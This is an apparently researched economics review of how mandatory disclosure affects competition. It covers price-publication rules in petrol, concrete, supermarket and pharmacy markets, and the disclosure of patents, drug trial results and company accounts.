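Listed companies can also signal to each other through the reports they have to make to investors. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, studied this using the leniency laws that many foreign countries adopted, which let a cartel member escape punishment by confessing first. These laws made secret agreements riskier for American firms that did business there.

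After these changes, the American firms began publishing more detail about their customers, contracts and products. Companies must publish their important customer contracts but can ask to black out sensitive parts. HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where Žaldokas worked, reports that firms exposed to the new laws became less likely to do so. They also discussed their products more in earnings calls, the conference calls in which executives answer analysts' questions. Firms that disclosed more in these ways were more profitable afterwards.

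The economist Leslie Marx, who discussed the paper at an FTC conference, understood its argument to be that firms had switched from explicit to tacit collusion. That is plausible, but the first finding could have other explanations. A firm in a secret cartel has good reason to hide its contracts from the authorities, and less reason once the cartel has broken up. Higher profits are harder to explain this way, since a firm that leaves a cartel should earn less. But the link with profits is only a correlation, and firms that expect to do well may also be more willing to talk about their business.

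The blog post *Is the Cost of Transparency in Financial Markets Corporate Collusion?* (2020), by the same authors, gives a clearer example. On a 2008 earnings call, U-Haul's chief executive complained that Avis Budget, its main competitor in one-way truck rentals, had failed to match a recent U-Haul move. Avis Budget's managers could listen to the call or read the transcript.

### When information makes firms compete harder

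Firms in these models anticipate that rivals will retaliate. Real managers may instead copy whichever firm did best last year, and then seeing rivals' results can sharpen competition.

Suppose three farms sell strawberries in the same town. Each box costs 40 pence to grow, and the price in pence is 100 minus the total number of boxes. If each farm brings 10 boxes, the price is 70 pence and each earns 300 pence, which is the most they can earn together. If one farm brings 20 boxes instead, the price falls to 60 pence, and that farm earns 400 pence while the other two earn 200 each. Farms that can see each other's results will see that the one with the most boxes made the most money. But if the other two copy it and also bring 20 boxes, the price falls to 40 pence and nobody earns anything.

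Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) tested this in a laboratory market where people played the part of firms. Some players did copy the most successful firm when they could see what it had done, which made their markets more competitive. Overall, information about rivals' output and profits made competition fiercer, while information about demand and costs made it weaker.

Overgaard and Møllgaard summarise two surveys of laboratory work on collusion, by Jan Potters and by Marco Haan and colleagues, and call the evidence inconclusive. The clearest finding is that firms coordinate better when they can tell each other what they intend to do. Information about rivals' past actions has less certain effects, though reliable figures on competitors' prices help an explicit cartel police itself. Letting buyers ask individual firms for discounts sometimes cancels the firms' gains from communicating.

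This gives some reason to doubt that publishing past figures always helps firms coordinate. But laboratory players usually spend an hour or two with strangers, while concrete producers watch the same neighbours for decades. The petrol stations that Byrne and de Roos studied took about three years to learn to coordinate. Experienced managers in a small market will probably copy an aggressive rival less readily than students do, but people running a new kind of business may behave more like the students.

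Information about future costs can weaken coordination even among firms that look ahead. In August 2014 Chile began limiting how much the wholesale price of petrol could change from week to week, so stations knew more about their future costs. Lemus and Luco (2020), in *Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs*, argue that this made coordination less valuable. A station charging a monopoly price gains more when its costs fall than it loses when they rise by the same amount, so unpredictable costs raise its average profit. Steadier costs reduce that profit, and so reduce A, the loss when coordination breaks down.

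Their data fit the argument. Chilean stations' margins fell by about 45% relative to those of French stations, though the two countries may have reacted differently to the collapse in oil prices that autumn. A comparison within Chile is more convincing. Lemus and Luco took it as a sign of coordination when one station started most of the price changes in a market. Margins fell by 5.5% in markets where one station led very clearly and by 0.6% where hardly any station did. This effect is much smaller than the one in the comparison with France, but it is the one the theory predicts.

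### What breaks coordination

Even firms that see everything their rivals do may be unable to avoid competing, because high prices attract new firms and each additional firm makes coordination harder. Suppose equal firms share the monopoly profit, any one of them can take the whole market for one period by undercutting slightly, and open competition leaves them with no profit. The lowest discount factor at which they can sustain the monopoly price is then 0.50 with two firms, 0.75 with four and 0.90 with ten. *Collusive Duopoly* (Blair, Mak and Bonham, 2007) examines flights between the Hawaiian islands, where Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines had agreed to reduce capacity. Fares rose, and tacit coordination may have kept them high after the agreement expired, but a price war followed when a third airline entered. Publication can speed up entry by showing outsiders where the profits are.

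Unequal firms find it harder to agree on a price, as the Justice Department observed of the airlines, and one of them may want to break the agreement. A producer with low costs and idle lorries has a lot to gain by undercutting its rivals and less to fear from a price war. If its temptation is 10 and its loss from breakdown is only 2, its critical discount factor is 0.83. Coordination fails if this firm is unwilling to hold back, even if its rivals are willing.

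Transparency does little to help firms coordinate when orders are large and infrequent. If four engineering firms compete for one big contract every three years, they may all learn the winning price the same afternoon, but they can't retaliate until the next contract. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit three years away is worth about 0.75 times as much as the same profit today, which is right at the borderline for four firms to be able to coordinate. If the contracts came up every month, the same firms could coordinate easily.

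Impatience has the same effect. A firm close to bankruptcy needs the extra sales now, and a firm whose product will soon be obsolete has few future profits to protect. In a race for a single prize, there may be no later round in which the losers can retaliate.

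## Why did other price mandates raise prices in some markets and lower them in others?

The coordination models described so far leave out what customers learn when a law makes firms publish prices. Danish builders got little use from the published figures, but customers in other markets had more recent figures and used them, and prices sometimes fell.

### How informed buyers affect coordination

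Informed buyers make undercutting more profitable, but they also make price wars more costly for the firms. The two concrete producers each earned 10 a quarter when both held back, 16 when one secretly undercut the other, and 4 when both competed. The temptation T and the loss from breakdown A were both 6, so the critical discount factor was 0.50. If builders get better at comparing prices, a producer that undercuts wins more of them and earns 19, so T rises to 9. When both compete, each has to charge less to keep its customers and earns only 3, so A rises to 7. The critical discount factor rises to 9/(9 + 7) = 0.56, so coordination is harder.

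A mandate can also make high prices easier to sustain. A producer that undercuts can't win more than the whole market, so once most builders compare prices, informing the rest adds little to T, the gain from undercutting. It may still make price wars fiercer, which raises A, the loss from a price war. If undercutting earns 17 and open competition only 1, T is 7 and A is 9, and the critical discount factor falls to 0.44.

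Publishing prices informs rival firms as well as customers. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure*, models both effects with two petrol stations at opposite ends of a road. Some drivers know both prices and weigh them against the distance. The others don't know the prices and split evenly between the stations. If a station cuts its price, only the informed drivers respond, and the other station finds out after a delay. In this model, the price the stations can sustain falls as more drivers become informed and rises as the delay gets shorter.

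A simplified version, in which drivers like both stations equally, shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the stations together sell 10,000 litres a day, and each earns a margin of 10 pence a litre when both keep prices high. Driving the length of the road costs a driver the equivalent of 3 pence a litre. If half the drivers are informed, a station that undercuts its rival does best by cutting its margin to 8 pence, which earns it £533 a day instead of £500. In a price war, both margins fall to 6 pence and each station earns £300. If three quarters of drivers are informed, a station can earn up to £613 by undercutting, and each station earns £200 in a price war.

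| Drivers who know both prices | T | A | Critical discount factor if the rival notices the same day | If the rival notices a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £33 | £200 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 75% | £113 | £300 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Suppose a new law raises the informed share of drivers from 50% to 75%. If stations used to need a day to notice each other's price cuts and the law lets them notice the same day, the critical discount factor falls from 0.38 to 0.27, which makes coordination easier. If they could already see each other's prices the same day, it rises from 0.14 to 0.27, which makes coordination harder. The two cases differ only in what the stations knew before the law. Real stations value tomorrow's profit far more than any of these figures require, so only the direction of the change is informative.

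### Chilean petrol

In February 2012 the Chilean government ordered petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The website started with the Santiago region in March, and the rest of the country joined in groups until July, so Luco could compare stations in regions that had joined with stations in regions that hadn't yet. He followed six of the largest cities from January 2010 to December 2013. His prices came from a consumer agency that had been visiting stations since long before the website existed, so the method of collecting them didn't change when the policy began.

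Luco found that margins rose by about 9%, or 6.5 pesos a litre. Most of the rise came quickly, since he got nearly the same figure when he dropped all the data after August 2012. The increase was between 8 and 11% whichever city he left out. In most of his estimates, the four big brands raised their margins by similar amounts, which is what he would expect if the website helped all of them coordinate. He found that a merger, shared ownership of stations and stations advertising their other services did not explain the rise.

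The effect differed widely between neighbourhoods. Margins rose by around 12% in the areas with the lowest incomes and fell by 4% in those with the highest. Luco used data from a smartphone app that recorded where people were when they looked up petrol prices, and found that people in richer areas searched more. Once he took searching into account, income no longer had a statistically significant effect. Where people searched very little, margins rose as searching increased, but where they searched a lot, margins fell.

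Luco argues that stations everywhere started using the website at once, while drivers took it up more in some places than in others. Where few drivers looked, the main effect was that stations could watch each other's prices. But the app data don't show whether a user was a driver or a station manager checking competitors' prices, which might partly explain why margins at first rose with searching. The link between searching and margins is also only a correlation, as Luco acknowledges.

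The estimate of the average effect is stronger, but most of the useful variation behind it comes from a few months, because no region was left to compare with by July 2012, and the six cities joined in only four groups. Luco used statistical methods designed for such small numbers. He also repeated the analysis with random start dates for the website, and concluded that the result was unlikely to be chance.

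The website helped drivers who used it. Luco estimates that someone who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save between $8 and $38 a year by going to the cheapest station nearby instead of a random one. He also estimates that the average station made about $27,000 more in 2013 than it would have without the website.

### German petrol and diesel

Germany introduced a similar rule in September 2013. Stations have to report every price change in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, the competition authority, which passes the data to apps and websites. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices*, compared German stations with French ones, which had been reporting their prices since 2007 and faced no new rule at the time. They weighted the French stations so that their prices matched German price movements before the rule. After it took effect, petrol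 prices in Germany fell by about 2.7% relative to France, and diesel prices by about 1.8%.

A price change of a few per cent can be a large share of a filling station's margin, because tax and crude oil make up most of the pump price. Montag and colleagues estimate that margins at 5 pm, when most Germans fill up, fell by about 3 euro cents a litre for petrol and 2 for diesel. Average gross margins were around 11 cents the year before.

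The difference between the two fuels is the most informative part of the study because the same stations sell both. The number of rivals and what the stations know about each other are therefore the same, but the customers differ. Diesel cars cost more to buy and less to run, so they suit people who drive a lot. In 2013 and 2014 the average diesel car covered 20,500 km a year and the average petrol car 11,000 km. Diesel drivers therefore had more reason to know where fuel was cheap. Before the rule, apps that relied on drivers to report prices received about 64% more reports per diesel car than per petrol car.

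Montag and colleagues had predicted that petrol prices would fall more. In their model, "shoppers" know every price and buy from the cheapest station, while other drivers stop at a random one. A station can charge a high price and sell only to drivers who happen to pull in, or cut its price to win the shoppers. A publication rule turns some of the other drivers into shoppers, but fewer where many drivers are already shoppers, because much of the information goes to people who already have it.

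In one example, five stations with no costs sell to drivers who will pay up to €2.50, and the rule informs a random 20% of all drivers. If 15% of drivers were already shoppers, the model's formula implies that the lowest price a station would ever charge falls from €1.33 to €0.75. If 30% were, it falls only from €0.80 to €0.51. The rule can only lower prices in this model because the stations never coordinate and always know each other's prices.

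That assumption was reasonable for Germany. In 2011 the Cartel Office found that the large oil companies required their branded stations to collect competitors' prices and report them to the company several times a day. The companies could already detect a rival's price change within hours, so the new database gave drivers much more new information than it gave the companies.

Montag and colleagues took their German prices from drivers' reports to an app before the rule and from the official database after it. If some of the reports came from stations advertising their own low prices, the true fall would be larger than the estimate. They found similar results with official weekly averages for the whole EU. A more serious problem is that German stations change their prices about four times a day, so they may have cut prices at 5 pm while raising them at hours when fewer people compare. A simple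 comparison of industry margins suggests that the overall fall was 1 to 2 cents a litre.

The effect also shrank over time, from a peak in January 2014, when Google searches for petrol apps were still high, to between 1 and 2% for both fuels. Publicity seems to have helped lower prices. When a Munich radio station began announcing the cheapest places to fill up several times a day, prices in its reception area fell by a further 0.2% for petrol and 0.5% for diesel. Similar announcements by a station near the Czech border had no measurable effect. Fuel was about 20 cents a litre cheaper across the border, so drivers who cared about price were probably already buying it there.

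In a ProMarket article, Montag concludes that publishing prices is most likely to help customers who know little about them, in markets where sellers already know a lot about each other and there are at least three competitors. He also credits the German design, which gave developers free and easy access to the data. Within a year, the Cartel Office listed 44 websites and app makers that used it. He thinks Chile and Australia made access harder.

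### Supermarkets, motorways and pharmacies

In Israel, where the law made supermarkets put their prices online, low-price chains did much to inform customers, few of whom would compare thousands of items themselves. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that price differences between shops shrank quickly after the law took effect, and that the overall price level fell several months later. According to Montag and colleagues' account of the study, low-price chains used the published data in their advertising. Customers have more reason to believe a supermarket's claim to be cheap if they can check it against official figures. The chains gained from publicising the comparison because it brought them customers.

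Road signs on Italian motorways showed drivers the prices at nearby stations when they needed to compare them. Federico Rossi and Pradeep Chintagunta studied prices before and after the signs went up. The average price fell by 1 euro cent a litre, or about 20% of the stations' margin, according to Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices*, a summary from the university where Chintagunta works. Drivers didn't need to install an app to use the signs. But few drivers will leave a motorway to look for cheaper fuel, so motorway stations' customers may have been unusually uninformed before the signs went up, and signs might do less in a town.

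If price comparisons can lower prices, removing them should be able to raise prices, and something like this happened in Chilean pharmacies. Three chains made 92% of the country's pharmacy sales, and from January 2007 they fought a price war, selling many medicines below cost. On 6 November 2007 a court banned Cruz Verde, the largest advertiser of price comparisons, from running them. The first lasting coordinated price increase came on 3 December, and over the next few months the chains raised the prices of more than 200 medicines. *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2025) estimates that customers became much less responsive to price differences after the ban, so undercutting the others would have won a chain too few customers to be worthwhile.

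The chains also chose the prices by communicating through the laboratories that supplied them. This was explicit collusion, so the ban alone cannot explain it. The argument is that the ban made the agreement stable, because no chain had much to gain by breaking it.

### Coordination in Perth took years to develop

Most of these studies follow a market for a year or two after the law changed, which may be too short. Byrne and de Roos saw the dominant firms gradually learn to coordinate in the petrol market of Perth, Australia, where a publication law was in force throughout. Since 2001, stations there have had to report the next day's price by 2 pm, and the government publishes the prices on a website. Drivers can therefore see today where petrol will be cheap tomorrow, which makes Perth's scheme more useful to them than most.

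For about eight years, stations don't seem to have used the published prices to coordinate. Then, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices*, a 2026 opinion piece that recounts the study, they began raising prices every Thursday and cutting them by exactly 2 cents a litre on each of the following days. BP, which had 22% of the stations, led the increases by raising prices at about fifteen stations on Wednesday. Competitors could see those prices on the government's website and follow on Thursday. Margins, which had been around 5 cents a litre before 2010, doubled.

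Luco summarizes the research as showing that Perth's stations needed twelve years to learn to use the scheme as an effective cartel would. A study of Perth that ended in 2005 might have found the law harmless. The German estimates cover only the first year, and the Chilean ones less than two, so neither can rule out a similar slow change. Coordination might have developed in Perth without the website, since stations have learned to coordinate in places with no such law. But BP's Wednesday signal worked partly because its competitors could count on seeing it the same afternoon.

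### The chain that stopped looking

In Melbourne, a data company called Informed Sources collected petrol prices from every station of the five largest chains every 15 or 30 minutes and shared them with all five chains, but not with drivers. In 2014 the Australian competition authority (the ACCC) took Informed Sources and the chains to court, alleging that a chain could use the service to propose a price increase, see whether the others followed, and withdraw it if they didn't. The parties settled in December 2015. Coles, which had the largest market share, agreed to leave the service, and according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), it promised not to use any similar service for five years. Informed Sources also agreed to sell its data to outside firms such as app makers.

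*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) found that after Coles left in April 2016, its average margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre and those of the other four chains rose by 3.4 cents, increases of around 50%. In the simple theory, prices should have fallen, because the other chains could undercut Coles with less risk of being noticed.

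The settlement didn't give drivers or Coles's rivals the information the ACCC had expected. App makers showed almost no interest in the data, so drivers learned little. Informed Sources sent people to write down Coles's prices by hand and soon covered about 80% of its stations, so the other chains could still see most of Coles's prices once a day. But Coles could no longer follow theirs closely.

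Byrne and colleagues argue that this lack of information helped Coles keep its prices high. In their model, two chains sell to the same drivers, and each chain's most profitable margin is halfway between a fixed amount, say 8 cents, and its rival's margin. If both set prices at once, both end up with a margin of 8 cents. Suppose instead that Coles chooses first and can't respond to the other chain's choice. If Coles chooses 12 cents, the other chain's best choice is 10. Coles then makes only 37.5% of the sales, but it earns 4.5 cents for every litre the two chains sell in total, up from 4 cents. The other chain earns 6.25 cents on the same basis.

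If Coles could have seen its rival charging 10 cents, it would have wanted to drop to 9. The rival would have responded by dropping to 8.5, and they would soon have been back at 8. Because Coles couldn't see or respond to price changes quickly, its rivals could rely on its high price lasting for a while, so they had less reason to price far below it. They did undercut Coles, as the simple theory predicts, but at a higher price level.

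This is visible in the prices. A typical Coles station cut its price 1.7 times in the first tenth of each price cycle while Coles used the service, and 0.5 times after it stopped. The other chains kept changing prices as often as before, but by smaller amounts. In a consumer survey, the share of Melbourne respondents who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% in 2015 to 30% in 2017, though each figure comes from fewer than 200 people. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose by 4% and its rivals' profits by 38 to 77%. This may explain why no chain had left voluntarily, since each would have preferred that a competitor leave.

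This is a before-and-after comparison, with no similar market where Coles stayed in the service. Prices in Sydney moved in the same way, but Coles left the service there too. A national trend in margins could therefore account for part of the rise, though it would not easily explain why only Coles suddenly began changing its prices less often. Coles's prices separated from the others' in March 2016, about a month before its contract ended, and Byrne and colleagues can only guess that it had already lost access to the data. The paper discloses that two of the five economists had worked for the ACCC on the case and a third for 7-Eleven, one of the chains.

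The original service may have done harm even though the remedy failed. Byrne also presented research on seven years of Melbourne prices. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, he found that the chains had used the platform to coordinate, which raised margins by about 30%. So margins may have risen when all the chains could see each other's prices, and again when one chain lost that access.

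*Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why removing one chain left the coordination intact. Melbourne's prices fall gradually until they are close to the wholesale cost, and then all the chains raise them by about 15% within a few days. The chain that goes first loses customers until the others follow, so it is more willing to go first if it knows they will see the increase immediately. Coles could still go first after it left, because the other four were watching its stations. In the paper's model, the increases stall only if at least two large chains can't see each other's prices and going first is expensive. Nobody has tested in Melbourne whether keeping large chains from seeing each other's prices would stop the increases.

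### What separates the cases

| Market | Who used the data | How quickly | Sellers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete, around Aarhus | Mainly producers | About three months late | Three or four | Prices of the published grades rose 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Stations everywhere, drivers in some areas | Within 15 minutes | Four main brands | Margins rose 9% on average and fell 4% in the richest areas |
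| Perth petrol | Drivers and stations | A day in advance | Several chains, led by BP | Margins doubled, but only after eight years or more |
| German petrol and diesel | Mainly drivers, as companies already had prices | Immediately | Typically three or four rivals within 5 km | Prices fell 2.7% and 1.8%, later 1–2% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Cheap chains, in advertising | Online | Several chains | Prices fell after some months |
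| Italian motorway fuel | Passing drivers | On road signs | Nearby stations on the same road | Prices fell by 1 cent, about 20% of margins |
| Melbourne petrol, after Coles left | Coles's four rivals | 15–30 minutes, but daily for Coles's prices | Five | Margins rose about 50% |

How quickly prices were published doesn't explain which markets became more expensive. Prices rose in Denmark, where the published figures were three months old, and fell in Germany, where they were seconds old. The number of sellers doesn't explain much either. Luco found no clear link between the number of nearby competitors and the rise in margins, although Montag reports that German stations with more competitors cut their prices slightly more.

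Prices tended to fall where publication gave buyers a lot of new information and sellers little. German oil companies already had each other's prices, so publication mainly informed drivers. Prices rose in Denmark, where producers learned something new and few builders could use the information. American grain railways' rates also rose after disclosure, perhaps for the same reason. Chile had both outcomes, depending on how much drivers searched. Melbourne doesn't fit this pattern, but the change there wasn't a publication law. One firm lost information that its rivals kept, and drivers gained almost nothing.

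The evidence on buyers is the stronger half of this explanation. In Chile and Germany, researchers could compare more and less informed customers within one country and under one law, and the results agree. What sellers knew beforehand varied mostly between countries, which also differed in many other ways. Only the German study had an official investigation that recorded how closely firms were already watching each other. Because margins rose as his model predicts, Luco infers that Chilean stations used the website to monitor rivals, but he has no records of what they looked at. Chile's brands may also have been collecting each other's prices for years, in which case something else must explain the difference from Germany.

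Luco mentions two studies of the same scheme, South Korea's online petrol prices. Both examined whether margins changed as more people got smartphones. One found that margins rose slightly and the other that they fell.

Britain's new register of petrol prices mostly resembles the German one, including in its use of apps, so the German result is the best available guide to its first year or two. How well that result applies to Britain depends on how much British retailers could already see of each other's prices. In later years, they may find new uses for the public data, as firms in Perth did long after the first evaluations were complete.

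The sizes of these effects are not a reliable guide to markets that work differently. Most of the cases involve petrol, which is nearly identical wherever it's sold. Drivers buy it every week or two, and a station can match a rival's price the same day. In other markets, buyers may purchase once a decade, care mostly about quality, or be unable to judge the published information. A study of petrol can't show how much those buyers would gain from publication, or how soon their suppliers would learn to use the information.

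## What do firms do when rivals' research must be disclosed?

Matching a rival's research result takes a company longer than matching a rival's price, which a petrol station can do within the hour. Safety reports describe experiments and their results, so they are more like research than like price lists. The best evidence on how competitors react to disclosure comes from laws that made patent applications, drug trial results and company accounts public.

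### Patent applications

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description that other specialists could follow. Until 2000, the US patent office released that description only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after the application, and it never released failed applications. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the office publishes applications filed since 29 November 2000 after 18 months. Congress wanted to stop American researchers from wasting money on work that foreign competitors had already done. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

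Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 whose owners had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the law changed when the American patent became public but not when the European one did. Comparing the two removes any difference in how good or fashionable the inventions were.

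Later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7% more citations from other inventors over ten years than their European twins did, relative to before, and received their first few citations 25 to 29% sooner. The citations came sooner partly because nobody can cite a secret application. The extra citations are stronger evidence that knowledge spread, because Hegde and colleagues counted them from the day each patent became public. The gains were largest in fields where the patent office had been slowest, and firms cited their own earlier patents about as often as before. Both findings fit the idea that the law spread knowledge between firms.

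The evidence on duplicated work is weaker. Overlap between the most similar patents and later ones fell by about 2%, while more loosely related patents became more alike. Hegde and colleagues infer that inventors stopped repeating work they could now see and built on it instead. But the drop among the most similar patents disappeared when the researchers compared the patents' wording rather than their technical categories. Inventors also abandoned up to 5% fewer applications, though this figure comes from a simple comparison of the years before and after the law, a period that included the end of the dot-com boom.

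Large firms, at least, did not cut their research in response. The law reduced secrecy most for companies in fields with long patent delays. Among listed companies with sales above $50 million, publication an additional 1.4 years earlier was associated with about 4% more spending on research and development (R&D). Hegde and colleagues compare this to raising the American tax credit for R&D from 20% to 26%. The law's opponents wanted to protect small inventors, who are not in this sample, so the result addresses only part of their objection.

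The law also protected the firms that disclosed. A patent owner can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant. An applicant who gives up foreign protection can keep the application secret until the grant, and about 8% choose to. *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* (Kadowaki and Nagaoka, 2024) adds that early publication helps inventors establish sooner that they were first. Followers therefore learned more quickly without the leaders losing their exclusive rights.

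### When a competitor's drug fails

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally tests it on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests whether it works in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 is meant to confirm the results in up to 3,000. A quarter to a third of the drugs that enter Phase 2 move on to Phase 3.

Suppose a company is partway through a Phase 2 trial and needs another $25 million to finish it. It thinks it has a 40% chance of a drug worth $80 million, an expected value of $32 million, so it continues. Then a rival's drug for the same disease fails. If that drug worked in a completely different way, the company learns little about its own drug but has one fewer competitor. Its drug might now be worth $100 million if it succeeds, which raises the expected value to $40 million. But if both drugs act on the same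 protein, the company might cut its estimated chance of success to 20%. The expected value is then only $20 million, even with the rival gone, and the company should stop.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines how companies resolve this conflict, using drug projects in clinical development between 1997 and 2014. When another company's drug with the same technology failed, the rate at which companies abandoned their own Phase 2 projects rose by 23%. The rate more than doubled if the failed drug was also for the same disease, and rose by 18% if it was for a different one. The failure of a drug that treated the same disease in another way had no effect on average, and encouraged companies to continue only where there was already little competition. Companies with drugs in the final phase reacted less to all of these failures.

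Similar drugs may also fail independently at around the same time because they share a flaw. Krieger found that his results persisted when he focused on projects that companies were less likely to have dropped for independent reasons. He estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors, they would have run 3.7% more quarters of Phase 2 trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

### What the 2007 reporting law changed

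Krieger studied failures that became known, whether or not a law required their disclosure. In 2007 the FDA Amendments Act required companies to post summary results of many trials on a public register or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, compared companies that had known different amounts about each other's trials before the law. They found that companies suspended more ongoing projects afterwards, mainly because they learned from others' failures, and that companies short of money reacted more strongly.

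Hsu and colleagues also found that companies started fewer new projects after the law. The findings are evidence that companies quit projects, but there is little sign that they dropped doomed ones to start better ones. This doesn't prove that total research fell, since some companies may have spent the money on drugs they were already developing.

Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, likewise found that companies abandoned more trials when more of their peers disclosed closely related results. They also became less likely to publish their own results, especially where competition was fierce. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found a similar link between competition and secrecy, and attributed it to companies trying to limit what their rivals learn. A company can therefore use its rivals' results from the register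 while publishing few of its own.

For years the law did little to prevent this. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues explain in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that its rules on timing were vague and the authorities did not enforce them. The law also didn't require results for drugs that the FDA never approved, which excluded many failures. Some of the learning that Hsu and colleagues found must therefore have come from voluntary reports or from failed trials of drugs already on sale. According to HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, as many as 83% of trial results miss the one-year deadline.

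Companies that do report can still influence what others learn. According to Rotterdam School of Management, Chandrika Rathee, Sumeet Malik and Rossella Salandra found that under competitive pressure some companies rush to disclose before their rivals. Some also rewrite a trial's stated objectives after it has ended, or publish positively worded papers alongside the official results.

### Waiting for someone else's result

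A stricter FDA rule took effect in January 2017. It required companies to report trial results whether or not the FDA had approved the drug, and to give more detail about how they had measured those results. Cunningham and colleagues found that the share of completed Phase 2 trials with results reported within two years rose from 68% to 78%. For unsuccessful trials, it rose from 60% to 75%.

Drug development slowed at the same time. The median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. The share of Phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years averaged fewer than four active sites, such as hospitals treating patients, down from about eight.

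Cunningham and colleagues explain the slowdown with a model in which companies wait to learn from each other. Suppose two companies can each run a $30 million trial with a 40% chance of producing a drug worth $100 million, and that the two drugs would not compete. A company that starts now expects a profit of $10 million. Waiting two years makes any profit worth 20% less, but the company might see the other's result first. Because the drugs are similar, a success would raise its own chance to 70%, and a failure would lower it to 20%. It would run the trial after a success, expecting to make $40 million, and skip it after a failure. If it can see the result, its expected profit is therefore 0.4 × 40 = $16 million before the 20% reduction, compared with $10 million for running the trial blind.

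If there is a 30% chance that the other company will publish, waiting is worth 0.8 × (0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10), or $9.4 million, so both companies start immediately. If the chance is 80%, waiting is worth $11.8 million, and each would rather wait for the other to start. In one solution of the model, each company then has a 52% chance of starting immediately, so there is a 23% chance that neither does.

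Companies that compete for the same patients have another reason to wait, since waiting lets them avoid paying for a trial if a rival has already captured the market. In the model, publishing every result may not be best for society. If patients would benefit greatly from getting a drug earlier, the delay can do more harm than the wasted trials that publishing prevents.

Two findings support this explanation over a general slowdown in medicine. After 2017, but not before, companies were especially slow to finish trials when many similar trials had ended but had not yet reported results. Sponsors outside the industry also increased the share of results they reported within two years, from about 20% to about 60%, but their trials slowed much less, if at all.

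The main comparison is still between earlier and later years. The slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, slightly before the rule took effect. Companies may have been anticipating the rule, which was announced in 2014, or something else may already have been slowing trials down. Krieger thought that drug companies had very little incentive to wait for competitors, because strong patents and long, expensive trials make development a race. His data end before the rule, so the two accounts may describe different periods. Showing that a company reacts to a published failure is also easier than showing that it is waiting for one.

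### Company accounts

Competitors can use published accounts to find out which small firms have a profitable niche, even though accounts don't contain technical designs. European Union rules require limited-liability companies to publish accounts, including a report on their risks, research and strategy. Member countries can exempt smaller private firms from most of these requirements, and they set different size thresholds.

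Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used those differences to estimate the effect on research in up to 26 countries. To separate the effect of the thresholds from other national differences, they calculated what share of firms in each industry would have to report if every country had the same mix of firm sizes. Their innovation figures come mostly from a confidential survey, so firms had little reason to hide projects from competitors in their answers.

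Where reporting rules covered a further 10% of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated was about 5% lower. The average firm spent less on innovation, but total spending in the industry did not fall, because some larger firms spent more. Firms introduced fewer products and processes that they had developed themselves, but no fewer imitations. Reporting made it easier for firms to raise money, but not by enough to make up for what they lost by revealing information about their business.

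Germany barely enforced its reporting rules until 2007. Breuer and colleagues compared local markets where many firms had limited liability, and so had to start publishing their accounts, with markets where few did. Innovation fell more in the first group, and this time total spending fell too, mostly in markets with only one or two small firms. Such a firm can learn little from its few neighbours' accounts and has a lot to lose if a national company notices its margins.

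The gains in Europe went mainly to large, established firms. But the largest firms have to publish everywhere, so the thresholds mostly affect what smaller firms reveal. Breuer and colleagues can't tell whether large firms would still have gained if the law had newly required them to publish too. Their survey also counts anything new to the firm as an innovation, so it can't measure how valuable the lost innovations were.

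### Copy, avoid or speed up

A company that reads about a rival's research can copy what worked, avoid repeating what didn't, or work faster to stay ahead. Drug studies give the best idea of when companies do each, because researchers can see how similar two drugs are and whether they treat the same illness. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how other companies' reported results affect the chance that a company will start a Phase 2 trial in a given month. The table shows the change in that chance, in percentage points, when the number of reported results rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference.

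| Results from other companies | Their drug works in the same way | Their drug treats the same type of disease |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 | −1.08 |
| More failures | −1.17 | +1.86 |

The average chance of a start was only about 1% a month, so a typical drug's chance could not fall by as much as the table implies. The signs of the effects are therefore more informative than their sizes. Companies invest more when a similar approach succeeds, which looks like copying, and less when it fails. They invest less when a competitor for the same patients succeeds and more when it fails.

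A company's response to a rival's result depends heavily on how much the result reveals about its own project and on how many sales are still available. It may copy a success if there is room for a second product, but leave the field if the winner will take most of the sales. A company in its final trial has less reason to change course, because it has less left to spend and already knows a lot about its drug.

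Legal protection may affect whether a firm that discloses keeps investing. Patent applicants reveal their inventions but keep exclusive rights if the office grants the patent, and larger firms did more research after applications were published sooner. Financial accounts reveal profitable niches without giving the firm any such right, and many small firms stopped innovating. Other differences between the two settings, such as firm size, could explain this contrast.

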